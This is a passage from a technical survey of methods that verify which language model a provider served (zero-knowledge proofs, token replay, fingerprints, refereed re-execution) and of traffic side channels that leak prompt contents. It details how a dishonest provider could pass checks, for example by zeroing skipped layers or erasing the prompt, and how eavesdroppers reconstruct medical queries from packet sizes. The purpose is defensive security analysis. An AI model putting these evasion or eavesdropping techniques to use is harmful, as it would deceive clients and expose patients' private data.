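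Solberg compares Sable with its two predecessors, zkLLM and FlashProve. Per parameter and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, though part of that gain presumably comes from a newer GPU. Per active parameter, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on ordinary models, and 6 to 11 times less time than Sable does on a mixture of experts. FlashProve's figure also includes the time needed to hide the weights, but it was measured on shorter texts.

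Proving still takes much more GPU time than serving. FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time that the serving program vLLM needs to process the same tokens, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. For Sable the factor is 41 to 50, measured against Solberg's own serving program. The factor would be higher against a standard serving program, which processes large batches of prompts 2.7 times faster than Solberg's. FlashProve's figures cover only prompt processing, in which a GPU reads many tokens at once. Generating an answer takes more time per token, so the factor for a complete answer would be lower.

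Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. In the earlier price example, the answer itself cost the hospital 1.14 cents. A hospital might pay for a proof when a decision could end up in court, but probably not for every note. Downloading 135 MiB per answer is another obstacle, and Solberg describes Sable as a tool for auditors until a further proof compresses the first one.

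### The proved model and the served model

All of these systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, while providers normally serve a floating-point version. Song calls the integer version a surrogate and considers this gap more fundamental than the overhead of proving.

The integer model and the 16-bit model often pick different tokens. Solberg cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which their most likely tokens differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token answer would match completely less than once in a thousand cases. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

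An honest provider that serves the floating-point model therefore usually could not prove its answers exactly. The missing proofs would alarm the hospital needlessly and, as Song showed, leak information about hidden values.

FlashProve's default policy avoids the problem by checking only one token. The proof shows that this token is the integer model's most likely continuation of a given text, but not where that text came from. A provider could therefore write almost the whole answer with a cheap model and still obtain a valid proof for the last token.

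An optional policy checks every token of the reply but accepts tokens that aren't the integer model's top choice. Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed. The looser rule lets honest floating-point answers pass, but text from a closely related model might also pass. Neither policy verifies random sampling, and a shortened reply passes as a complete one.

*NanoZK* shows that its 16-bit tables changed the model's average score for predicting standard texts by less than $10^{-4}$. This supports the claim that the approximation is good, but an average is weak evidence that each token of a particular answer stays the same.

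Solberg's solution is to serve exactly the function that the proof covers. Sable defines every rounding step, table and tie-break as an integer rule, so each combination of prompt and seed has one correct reply. The proof then covers the whole reply, including sampling and the stop rule. Honest machines whose software follows the rules also produce bit-identical replies, whatever their chip or batch size.

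The provider gives up some speed and quality for this. Solberg's serving program generates tokens as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version when it handles one request at a time, but at 79% of that version's speed when it handles 32 at once. On standard texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the original, compared with 0.7% higher for the 8-bit floating-point version. On two newer Qwen3 models, the integer versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For the larger model, most of the loss in mathematics came from a change in answer style.

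Sable's function is also undefined for some inputs. If an intermediate value grows beyond the permitted range, the provider can't produce a proof, so a dishonest provider could refuse a request by falsely claiming that this happened. The hospital or an auditor can check the claim by running the function, but only if the model is open.

Serving the integer model that the proof covers is cleaner, provided that auditors test that model. If the provider advertises the floating-point model's benchmark results beside a commitment to the integer model, there is again a gap between the model tested and the model proved.

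### Bugs in the proof software

A flaw in the program that checks proofs could make it accept a false answer. FlashProve therefore writes the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proves that the protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. It also presents a slow verifier written in Lean and proves that this verifier accepts only what the protocol permits.

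In practice, clients would use a faster C++ verifier that, unlike the Lean version, is not formally verified, though the two agreed on every test. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them. The program that generates proofs has no formal guarantee either. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights, which would harm only the model owner.

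Solberg tested Sable by forging proofs, for example by claiming results that rely on sums wrapping around at the prime. The verifier rejected the forged proofs. Such tests find known kinds of mistakes but can't rule out others.

| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
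| Zero-knowledge proof for a closed model, as in *NanoZK* and FlashProve | Against provider and host: none. *NanoZK* can hide a hard-to-guess prompt from an outside auditor | Malicious client or auditor; relies on cryptographic assumptions and a prover without bugs; leaks the architecture, what the answers reveal and possibly proving time. Against host: none | Malicious provider; relies on the proof system and an independent test of the committed weights; covers the integer version | Malicious provider; relies on the proof system and a correct verifier; *NanoZK* claims an error of about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ for 32 layers; FlashProve checks one token by default | Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof; after the answer, usually minutes later |
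| Proof without zero knowledge for an open model, as in Sable | None; the provider and every verifier read the prompt and answer | Not applicable, because the weights are public | Malicious provider; relies on hash functions and a commitment that the client gets from elsewhere; covers the integer version | Malicious provider; relies on hash functions and a correct verifier; error at most $2^{-103}$ per attempt; covers every token, sampling and the stop rule | Anyone who may read the prompt and answer; after the answer, with a large download |

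## Spot checks, fingerprints and re-execution

Proving every step of an answer takes dozens of times the GPU time needed to serve it. Checking a random part of the work takes far less, but the verifier must accept a stated chance, or a stated amount, of undetected cheating. Most methods of this kind also need the verifier to hold the weights, read the prompt, or both.

### How many checks are enough

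Suppose a share $\sigma$ of the provider's work is wrong and the verifier checks one randomly chosen piece. It misses the problem with probability $1-\sigma$. If it checks $k$ pieces independently, all of them miss with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, so the chance of detection is

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

If a tenth of the work is wrong, 10 checks catch it 65% of the time and 44 checks catch it 99% of the time. These numbers don't depend on the size of the job, so spot checks suit large models. They work poorly for small changes. One altered token in a 500-token answer makes $\sigma = 0.002$, and 99% detection would take about 2,300 random checks, more than checking all 500 tokens.

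The formula also applies to audits of whole answers. Suppose a provider diverts a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model and the hospital audits one answer in a hundred. One request in a thousand is then both diverted and audited, and after about 4,600 requests the hospital has a 99% chance of having caught the provider. At 1,000 notes a day, that takes less than five days. But if each audit wrongly accuses an honest provider 1% of the time, the roughly 46 audits run by then give an honest provider a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

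All of this assumes that the provider gets one try. If a hash picks the pieces, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, a dishonest provider can keep hashing until the checks happen to land on honest pieces. The chance that at least one of $Q$ tries succeeds is at most $Q$ times the chance for a single try, so the verifier needs

$$Q(1-\sigma)^k \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \ge \frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\sigma)}.$$

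For $Q = 2^{64}$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, the ratio $Q/\varepsilon$ is $2^{104}$. This gives 104 samples at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 685 at $\sigma = 0.1$. FlashProve-Next's 105 and 691 are higher because Song reserves half of $\varepsilon$ for other ways the proof could fail, which raises the ratio to $2^{105}$.

If the client picks which pieces to check after the provider has committed, the provider gets only one try. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 40 samples then suffice for the same $\varepsilon$. The client has to record the commitment before it reveals its random choice, because otherwise the provider can see the choice and commit again.

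### Replaying tokens with the same random numbers

A verifier who has the weights can check a finished answer with a single pass through the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that this pass is three to five times as fast as generation. The hard part is deciding how much disagreement to allow, because machines that run the model correctly can still round differently.

Their Token-DiFR method uses only the tokens. Many serving programs draw a token by adding random noise to every score in the vocabulary and picking the highest total. If provider and verifier share a random seed, they add the same noise $g_i$. At temperature $T$ and with scores $\ell_i$, the verifier measures how far the provider's token $t^*$ falls short of the winner:

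$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

Suppose $T = 1$, "aspirin" scores 4.0 and "warfarin" 3.8, and their noise is 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 4.1 and 4.3, so an honest provider returns "warfarin" and gets $\delta = 0$. A provider that returns "aspirin" gets $\delta = 0.2$. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens from honest runs matched the verifier's choice exactly. The verifier caps very large values of $\delta$, averages $\delta$ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

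Honest noise determines the smallest change this test can detect. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $\delta$ from token to token, and let a cheat raise the average by $\Delta$. By the usual normal approximation, 1% false alarms and 95% detection require about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

tokens, so a cheat with half the effect takes four times as many. More tokens help only while $\Delta$ is larger than the differences among the honest machines themselves. If one approved type of GPU already raises the average by more than the cheat does, the threshold has to lie above both.

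Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with about a million output tokens for each configuration. They counted a deviation as detected if the test separated honest from dishonest batches almost perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Approximate token counts for the models with 8 billion parameters were:

| Deviation | Token-DiFR | Fingerprints of internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 100 to 500 tokens | 1 to 4 tokens |
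| Key-value cache reduced to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | About 4 tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | Not covered |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand tokens | Not covered |

A 500-token answer can therefore expose a 4-bit model, but the hospital would have to pool up to ten answers to detect an 8-bit cache. A pooled test gives one result for the whole batch, so it can't identify which patient's answer was wrong.

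With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the averaged score could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. One honest serving program also produced gaps with this model as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of the honest set because including it would have made the test unable to detect the 8-bit cache. They argue that the user has to decide which differences are acceptable.

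A simpler test measures only how probable the answer's tokens are under the genuine model. A provider running a 4-bit model can adjust its temperature until the average probability looks right, and the test then does little better than chance. Token-DiFR still caught the provider when this attack was tried, because the shared seed leaves very little choice at each token.

The provider must disclose its sampling method and let the client set the seed. Anyone can already spot-check an open model this way at temperature 0, where no seed is needed, but a malicious provider could serve the genuine model only at that temperature.

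### Fingerprints of internal values

Output tokens reveal little about which model produced them, since a cheaper model usually picks the same ones. The provider can instead send a *fingerprint*, a short summary of a vector inside the model, which the verifier compares with one it computes itself. TOPLOC (2025) records the positions and values of the 128 largest entries in the final vector. Song puts the fingerprint's size at 258 bytes per 32 tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, which fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

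Activation-DiFR multiplies the vector $a$ by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer rows than $a$ has entries. Provider and verifier derive $P$ from a shared seed, and the verifier measures the distance between $Pa$ and its own $P\hat a$. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers are enough to compare the vectors. To detect the 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when provider and verifier used the same type of GPU, and TOPLOC needed 0.56. With different types of GPU, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much, and TOPLOC needed 32.

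Fingerprints show that the genuine model would produce these internal values when it reads the text, but unlike token checks, they don't show that it wrote the text. A provider can write the answer with a model that needs less compute, then run the genuine one over it once to obtain valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this uses the compute the provider wanted to save. But by their own figure for prefill speed, the single pass takes only a fifth to a third as much compute per token as generation, so the provider still saves compute if the substitute uses little enough. They recommend using fingerprints and token checks together where the stakes are high.

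SVIP, an earlier system, trains a small additional model on the internal values, with a secret that the provider doesn't know. Anchuri and colleagues point out that SVIP relies on a trusted intermediary to hand out the secrets. The intermediary has to replace them regularly, because a provider can pose as a client and work them out from its own queries. Song cites rates below 5% for missed cheating and below 3% for false alarms. At 3%, a hospital that checked 1,000 notes a day would get about 30 false alarms daily.

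If the model is open, the hospital can run these tests itself, but it needs a GPU large enough for the model, and the provider still reads the note. If the model is closed, only the owner has the weights. The owner could use these tests to check a cloud company that serves the model on its behalf, but it would have to read the hospital's note to do so.

### Opening random parts of a committed trace

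Verifiers without a GPU can ask the provider to commit to all its intermediate values and then open a few. Anchuri and colleagues let the verifier follow a random path backward through the model. It starts at one output value $a_j$, asks for all the inputs $a_i$ that feed into it and checks

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is the layer's nonlinear function. It then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check one layer earlier, until it reaches the text that the client sent.

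The first method tried, checking a single random value, often missed a substituted model because the discrepancies appeared mostly in late layers. A path always passes through the late layers and ends at an input that the provider can't change.

The guarantee from Anchuri and colleagues covers a provider that runs a different model with substantially different behavior. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test never missed such a substitution, and they conclude that the chance of a miss is negligible. A finite number of trials supports only a weaker conclusion, because even 1,000 trials without a miss would be consistent with a miss rate of about 0.3%. The guarantee doesn't cover a lightly quantized copy, because such a copy behaves almost like the original.

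They also tested providers that forge the intermediate values by reconstructing plausible ones with gradient descent, working backward from a chosen output, or swapping scores in the final layer. All three strategies failed, but better ones may exist. A cautious verifier should also start one path at the score of the token it received. If the provider has swapped two of Llama-2's 32,000 scores, a randomly chosen path starts at one of them only once in 16,000 attempts on average.

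Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for a zkLLM proof, but the evidence is somewhat larger. Anchuri and colleagues say the method suits audits, where many queries raise the chance of detection, and providers that face penalties.

The openings reveal weights and intermediate values in plaintext. In an ordinary matrix layer, each output value is computed from the whole input vector at its token's position. If the weights are public, an outside auditor could match that vector to a token, as in the attack on stolen key-value caches, and learn words from the hospital's note.

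*TensorCommitments* also commits to the intermediate values, but treats them as values of a polynomial. For example, if $f(X) = X^2 + 1$, the provider proves that $f(3) = 10$ by dividing $f(X) - 10$ by $X - 3$, which gives $X + 3$ with no remainder. A false value such as 11 would leave a remainder. The verifier tests the division at one secret point $\tau$, which appears only in encoded form. Anyone who knows $\tau$ can calculate a number that makes a false value pass, so a trusted party has to create $\tau$ and then destroy it.

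The method adds 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and the verifier's work takes 0.12% of inference time. The verifier ranks layers by their influence on the answer to choose which ones to check. The paper reports up to 48% more robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method, which requires a GPU on the verifier's side. This relative figure doesn't give the hospital the probability that a wrong answer passes. *TensorCommitments* states that this probability depends on how the verifier picks the layers, and that the checks on the commitment don't establish where the committed values came from. A provider could therefore commit to an invented value and still produce a valid opening.

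### Two providers and a referee

The client can also send the same request to two providers and investigate only if their answers differ. Anchuri and colleagues include such a protocol, and the 2025 system Verde applies the idea to machine learning.

Suppose the hospital's two providers each commit to a trace of a million steps. They agree on the input but not on the answer, so their traces must diverge somewhere. A referee compares the traces at step 500,000. If they match, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range, and after 20 comparisons it has found one step where both providers used the same inputs but reached different results. It computes that step itself, using weights it checks against the published commitment, and rejects whoever got it wrong.

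This identifies the correct answer as long as one of the two providers is honest. Under that assumption, it needs no tolerance setting and catches even small amounts of cheating. The assumption fails if the providers belong to one owner or collude, because they can then return the same wrong answer and the referee never starts.

Different GPUs can round differently, so two honest providers could get different results and the referee would reject one of them. Verde therefore uses a library of operations that give identical bits on all hardware. Song reports that the library slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

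The hospital also pays for two runs and shows the note to two companies. Both need the weights, which a closed model's owner may not want to give to a competitor. Having more companies run the model makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but each one can read the note. Blockchains take replication furthest, since a whole group of nodes has to agree on each result. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchains don't provide confidentiality by themselves.

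### Zero-knowledge proofs of random samples

A provider can keep its weights secret by proving the sampled checks in zero knowledge. Song describes a related system by Lim and Yong (2026) that proves a few of a model's blocks but doesn't hide the weights. Proving 5 of Llama-2-70B's 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds. The system samples three internal blocks, and the provider can try a new selection every 12.5 milliseconds until it gets one that misses any wrong blocks. If half of the internal blocks were wrong, about one selection in eight would miss them all, so this would take roughly a tenth of a second. The random choices therefore need to come from outside the provider.

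FlashProve-Next samples enough operations to withstand such retries. The provider serves the model normally and records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. When the answer is finished, the provider commits to the recording. A hash of the request, the answer and the commitment then selects which operations to check. For each one, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights turn the recorded input into the recorded output, within a rounding tolerance. Because each check starts from the provider's own recorded input, rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

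The samples come from three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the answer, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a provider could generate the whole answer to a long prompt with a cheaper model and stay far below the 50% threshold. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, for example, generation is only about 5% of the computation.

Song tested ways of cheating on inference with Qwen3-0.6B. When an 8-bit version of the same weights was substituted, checks at the boundaries between layers flagged only 3.3% of the computation. Checks on every matrix product flagged all the quantized products, which account for 68% of the computation.

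One cheat exploited the fact that any matrix times zero is zero. A provider that skipped every other layer and recorded zeros for the skipped layers saved 38% of the computation, and only 0.011% of the work looked wrong. Song's repair also counts a piece of work as wrong if the steps it depends on, up to three steps back, were wrong. Song gives two figures for the share of work counted as wrong after the repair, 98.7% and 38%. At 38%, the cheat would still pass at the default threshold.

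Besides small edits to the answer, Song declares several other cheats out of scope. Two of them bear directly on the hospital's long notes:

- **Dropping weak connections.** In attention, a provider can skip earlier tokens that receive very little weight without exceeding the rounding tolerance. A provider that somehow knew the true weights in advance could save 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768. Recording one more number per attention head roughly halves this.
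- **Erasing the prompt partway.** A provider can replace the prompt's vectors with zeros above an early layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt in an 80-layer model while only about 4% looks wrong.

Song calls the second cheat exotic because a provider would have to build it specifically to satisfy the checks. That is a weak reason to exclude it when the threat model assumes a fully malicious provider. In the hospital's case, most of the model would never process the note, and nobody has measured how that would affect the answers.

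### Why a missing proof reveals something

False alarms waste the other verifiers' time and reduce their trust. In FlashProve-Next, they also threaten the model's secrecy, because whether rounding prevents an honest proof depends on hidden values.

The simulator in the definition of confidentiality cannot determine which requests should fail. If a proof fails once in $2^{20}$ responses, an attacker who sends $2^{20}$ requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A simulator that never fails is then easy to distinguish from the real service, and one that fails at random fails on the wrong requests. An attacker can also search for requests that fail under one suspected hidden prompt and succeed under another. Reporting the failure as an outage reveals the same bit.

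Song concludes that rounding must never cause an honest provider to fail the check. A fixed tolerance can't ensure this, because when large numbers nearly cancel, the small result keeps their rounding error and the relative error has no limit. FlashProve-Next instead calculates a tolerance for each operation from its inputs and from published limits on the GPU software's rounding error. A wider tolerance protects the secret but gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

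None of the 392,928 pieces of honest computation from two small models exceeded the tolerance. But the guarantee depends on the software staying within certain limits, and a default setting in PyTorch violated them. In one test, 2,268 of 3,024 rows exceeded the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. Settings that stay within the limits reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

With all 315 samples, the prototype took 65 minutes to prove a 152-token sequence on Qwen3-0.6B, about 1,000 times as long as the inference. A newer version with 153 samples, a weaker error bound of $2^{-20}$ and a faster GPU took about nine and a half minutes, or 103 times as long as the inference. It produced an 8 MiB proof, which a CPU checked in 11 seconds. Song has not yet proved zero knowledge for the newer version as a whole. To reduce the proving time, Song suggests committing to every response but proving only 1% of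 them. The provider must not know in advance which ones will be proved, and the hospital's chance of detecting cheating is then the same as with random audits.

| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token checks and fingerprints, as in TOPLOC, SVIP and DiFR | None against the provider or a verifier who replays the answer | None against a verifier who replays the answer | Malicious provider; relies on a threshold set from honest runs and, for token checks, a shared seed; changes smaller than honest noise pass | Same; usually for a batch of answers; fingerprints alone don't show which model wrote the text | Anyone with the weights, prompt and answer, plus the seed or fingerprints; after a few to several thousand tokens |
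| Committed trace with random openings | None against the provider; openings can reveal parts of the prompt to an outside auditor | None; openings reveal weights, or the model is public | Anchuri and colleagues: provider that runs a clearly different model; relies on experiments. *TensorCommitments*: relies on a trusted setup; error depends on the layers chosen | No general guarantee | The client without a GPU, after the answer |
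| Refereed re-execution, as in Verde | None against any of the providers; the referee sees the disputed step | None against any of the providers | Malicious providers, if at least one is honest; relies on hash functions and bit-identical operations | Same | The client or a referee, after all answers arrive and any dispute ends |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proof, as in FlashProve-Next | Against provider and host: none | Malicious client; relies on the proof system and on GPU software that respects its rounding limits; leaks what the API already returns. Against host: none | Malicious provider with $2^{64}$ tries; relies on the proof system; error at most $2^{-40}$, but only if at least half of a pool is wrong | Same; excludes small edits, dropped attention and an erased prompt | Anyone with the request, answer, commitment and proof; minutes to an hour later in the prototype |

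## What traffic, timing and outputs still reveal

Most constructions that hide the hospital's note still leak what the guarantee matrix lists as "sizes and timing" or "what the answers reveal". Researchers have used such leaks to identify diseases, extract stored text and reconstruct parts of conversations without breaking any encryption or hardware.

### Reading a stream by its packet sizes

TLS hides the text of an answer but adds a constant number of bytes to whatever the server sends, so a packet's size reveals the length of the text in it. Many chat services send each token as soon as the model produces it. DeepSeek's chat website wraps each token in 102 bytes of other data, according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *NetEcho*. If the site told the doctor "No dangerous interactions.", an eavesdropper would see packets of 104, 112, 115 and 103 bytes. Subtracting 102 from each gives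 the token lengths 2, 10, 13 and 1, counting the space before a word as part of its token.

Many sentences have the same sequence of token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) counted almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ... and a ..." with a four-letter and a five-letter noun. They narrowed the choice with two language models, one that predicted the first sentence of an answer from its token lengths and another that predicted each later sentence from its lengths and the previous prediction. Both models learned the assistant's usual phrases from sample chats. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. It affected services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, and Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each token.

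An eavesdropper may want to know only the topic of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft asked each of 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeating each question 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets, then tested them on wordings not used in training. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, but only 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models.

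McDonald and Bar Or also project the classifier's performance with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they expect it to find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. This projection rests on little data. For GPT-4.1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce that drop. Zero false alarms among 2,300 questions are also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of one in 800. At that rate, a classifier that found a fifth of the targets would raise about 64 false alarms for each one it found.

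An eavesdropper on the hospital's drug-checking tool has an easier task, because they already know the traffic concerns patients and only have to infer the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case with medical prompts from ten classes. Using only the packets, their classifier picked the right class 98.2% of the time on DeepSeek's website and 73.0% of the time on the GPT-4o API, which sends about two tokens per packet. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

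Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations with their packet patterns. The attacker then has a language model write a conversation that resembles the recorded ones with the closest patterns to the victim's and fits the observed lengths. The attacker sends this guess to the application, compares the new pattern with the victim's, and repeats the process. By their measures of similarity, Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70% of each conversation on average. They counted a guess as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original, which is a weak test for medical text because an answer that names the wrong drug could probably pass.

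The attacker also needs to know which model is answering, and the traffic can reveal that. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the response traffic, they also identified which of six categories the prompt belonged to, such as summarization or code generation, 67.4% of the time. They ran the models on their own server and assumed that the attacker had examples of every candidate, so accuracy against an unfamiliar service would probably be lower.

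### Several tokens at once

*Speculative decoding* makes packet sizes depend on the text in another way. A fast method, often a small model, proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The server sends several tokens together when the guesses are right but only one after a wrong guess, so predictable phrases produce large packets. Padding every token to the same length doesn't hide this, because the number of tokens per packet still varies.

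Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, recorded the packet patterns of 50 medical questions and then tried to recognize them in new traffic. On a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away, they identified the question 77.6% of the time at temperature 0.3 and 24.0% at temperature 1.0, where answers vary more. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. In another test, the attacker didn't know the questions and prepared with a list of 50 common diseases. The attacker named a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, versus 6% for random picks from the list.

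### Padding and fixed-rate sending

OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August 2025 after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. In the table below, the first three rows use the score from *Whisper Leak*, and the other rows show the share of the 50 medical questions that the attacker identified. REST and lookahead decoding are two forms of speculative decoding.

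| Defense | Attack before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random-length text in each packet, GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's service | 97.5% to 92.9% | Not reported |
| Five tokens per packet, GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% to 94.8%; a much larger drop for most other models tested | Text arrives in pieces |
| Dummy packets at random times, GPT-4o-mini | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Up to 48 random bytes per packet | REST: 100% to 27% | Five to eight times the text bytes |
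| One packet for every 20 generation steps | REST: 100% to 52%; lookahead decoding: 65% to 9.2% | Text arrives 20 steps at a time |
| Every packet filled to 1,024 bytes | Down to 2% | 230 times the text bytes |

McDonald and Bar Or think that random padding probably leaves no practical risk from current attacks, but they expect attackers to improve. Only the last row removes the signal completely, and only the signal from packet sizes. For an unpadded stream, the leakage function is

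$$L_{\text{open}}(x) = \big(s_{\text{in}},\ t_0,\ (s_1, t_1), \dots, (s_m, t_m)\big),$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the size of the request, $t_0$ its arrival time, and $s_i$ and $t_i$ the size and time of the answer's $i$-th packet. If the server fills every packet to the same size and the client rounds its request up to a size class $c_{\text{in}}$, the function shrinks to

$$L_{\text{pad}}(x) = (c_{\text{in}},\ t_0,\ t_1, \dots, t_m).$$

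The number of packets still reveals the answer's length. "No dangerous interactions." takes four packets, while a list of six interactions takes perhaps 150. Packet timing also leaks information. In the vLLM test, a classifier that saw only the gaps between packets identified 14.4% of the questions.

Sending at a fixed rate removes most of what is left. Suppose the server sends one packet every 0.1 seconds for ten seconds, whether or not it has text to send, and adds another ten seconds if the answer isn't finished. The observer then learns only

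$$L_{\text{fixed}}(x) = (c_{\text{in}},\ t_0,\ b),$$

where $b$ is the number of ten-second blocks. At 50 tokens per second, both answers fit into one block and look identical. The doctor waits at most 0.1 seconds longer for each piece of text and can read a short answer while the empty packets continue.

The factor of 230 overstates the extra bandwidth because it counts only the text, about 4.5 bytes per token. DeepSeek's API already wraps each token in about 264 bytes, so a 500-token answer takes 134 kilobytes. The fixed-rate stream, with 100 packets of 1,024 bytes and the same wrapping, takes 129 kilobytes.

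Compatibility is a bigger obstacle to padding than bandwidth is. Zhang and colleagues point out that padding departs from the message format most applications expect. They sorted applications into seven types and found full protection in only one, the chat websites that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. If a medical app uses a provider that pads its packets, the protection ends at the app's server, which usually streams the text to the doctor token by token. The classifier's accuracy was 92.0% on a chatbot built this way on GPT-4o, compared with 73.0% on the API itself.

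An attested gateway can have the same effect. Wang and Tian's program forwards each piece of the answer immediately in a new encrypted frame, and they declare traffic shape out of scope.

The hospital can avoid much of this by turning off streaming and waiting for the complete answer, but the waiting time still reveals roughly how long the answer is. McDonald and Bar Or cite an attack that used total response time to infer the target language of a translation.

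Fixed-rate sending works against an eavesdropper on the line but not fully against the host. The host can also watch the commands that a confidential VM sends to the GPU, so it can tell when the model stops generating even if packets keep leaving. To hide when generation stops, the model would have to generate a fixed number of tokens for every request, as in Kanpak and Unat's encrypted inference. That uses GPU time, which is more expensive than bandwidth.

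### Caches that clients share

The co-tenant who times vLLM's cache has to guess the beginning of the hospital's prompt exactly. Some services also use a *semantic cache*, which reuses the stored answer to a question with a similar meaning. McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack that times both kinds of cache. With a semantic cache, the attacker only has to ask about the right patient and disease, without knowing the wording of the hospital's form.

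A provider can prevent this by giving each client a separate cache. vLLM chains its block hashes, so adding a different secret value for each client to the first hash changes all the later ones. One client's prompt then never matches another's cached blocks.

The GPU then has to repeat work that clients could have shared. Suppose the provider puts a hidden 3,000-token prompt in front of every request. By Gordic's formula, the prompt's keys and values take about 375 MiB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and the GPU would have to compute and store them separately for each client. The provider could instead share the blocks that contain only its own text and add the secret value where the client's text begins. Co-tenants could then still test guesses about the hidden prompt, but not about the hospital's notes.

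The size of each cache partition also matters. If a whole hospital shares one partition, an employee can still use cache timing to find out what a colleague asked.

Clients with separate caches still share the GPU, and requests in the same batch slow each other down. A co-tenant can therefore tell how busy the service is, which reveals little about a particular note. The interference also makes timing attacks harder. Wei and colleagues found that simulated heavy load reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used only timing from 14.4% to 6.4%, but didn't affect the attack that used packet sizes.

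### Memory accesses in a confidential VM

A hypervisor can learn which memory pages a confidential VM uses by making a page unavailable and watching for the VM to try to access it. Rezabek and colleagues note that many attacks use the hypervisor's view of a program's execution in this way and need no physical access.

Multiplying by a weight matrix uses the same pages in the same order for any text, but the pages used to look up a token in a table depend on the token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the first step fetches a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token, which fills two 4-kilobyte pages. If the model runs on the CPU, as in the TDX tests by Chrapek and colleagues, a host that tracks pages of this size can learn every token of the note. On a confidential GPU, this lookup happens in memory that the host can't observe. However, the tokenizer usually still runs on the CPU,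 and *OTRO* found that its lookups are enough to reconstruct a prompt.

The program can hide which entry it looks up by reading the entire table every time. For 100,000 vectors of 8 kilobytes each, that is about 0.8 gigabytes per token. Running the lookup on the GPU has less overhead. The small tables of a tokenizer are easier to protect than the vectors.

### Neighbors on another GPU

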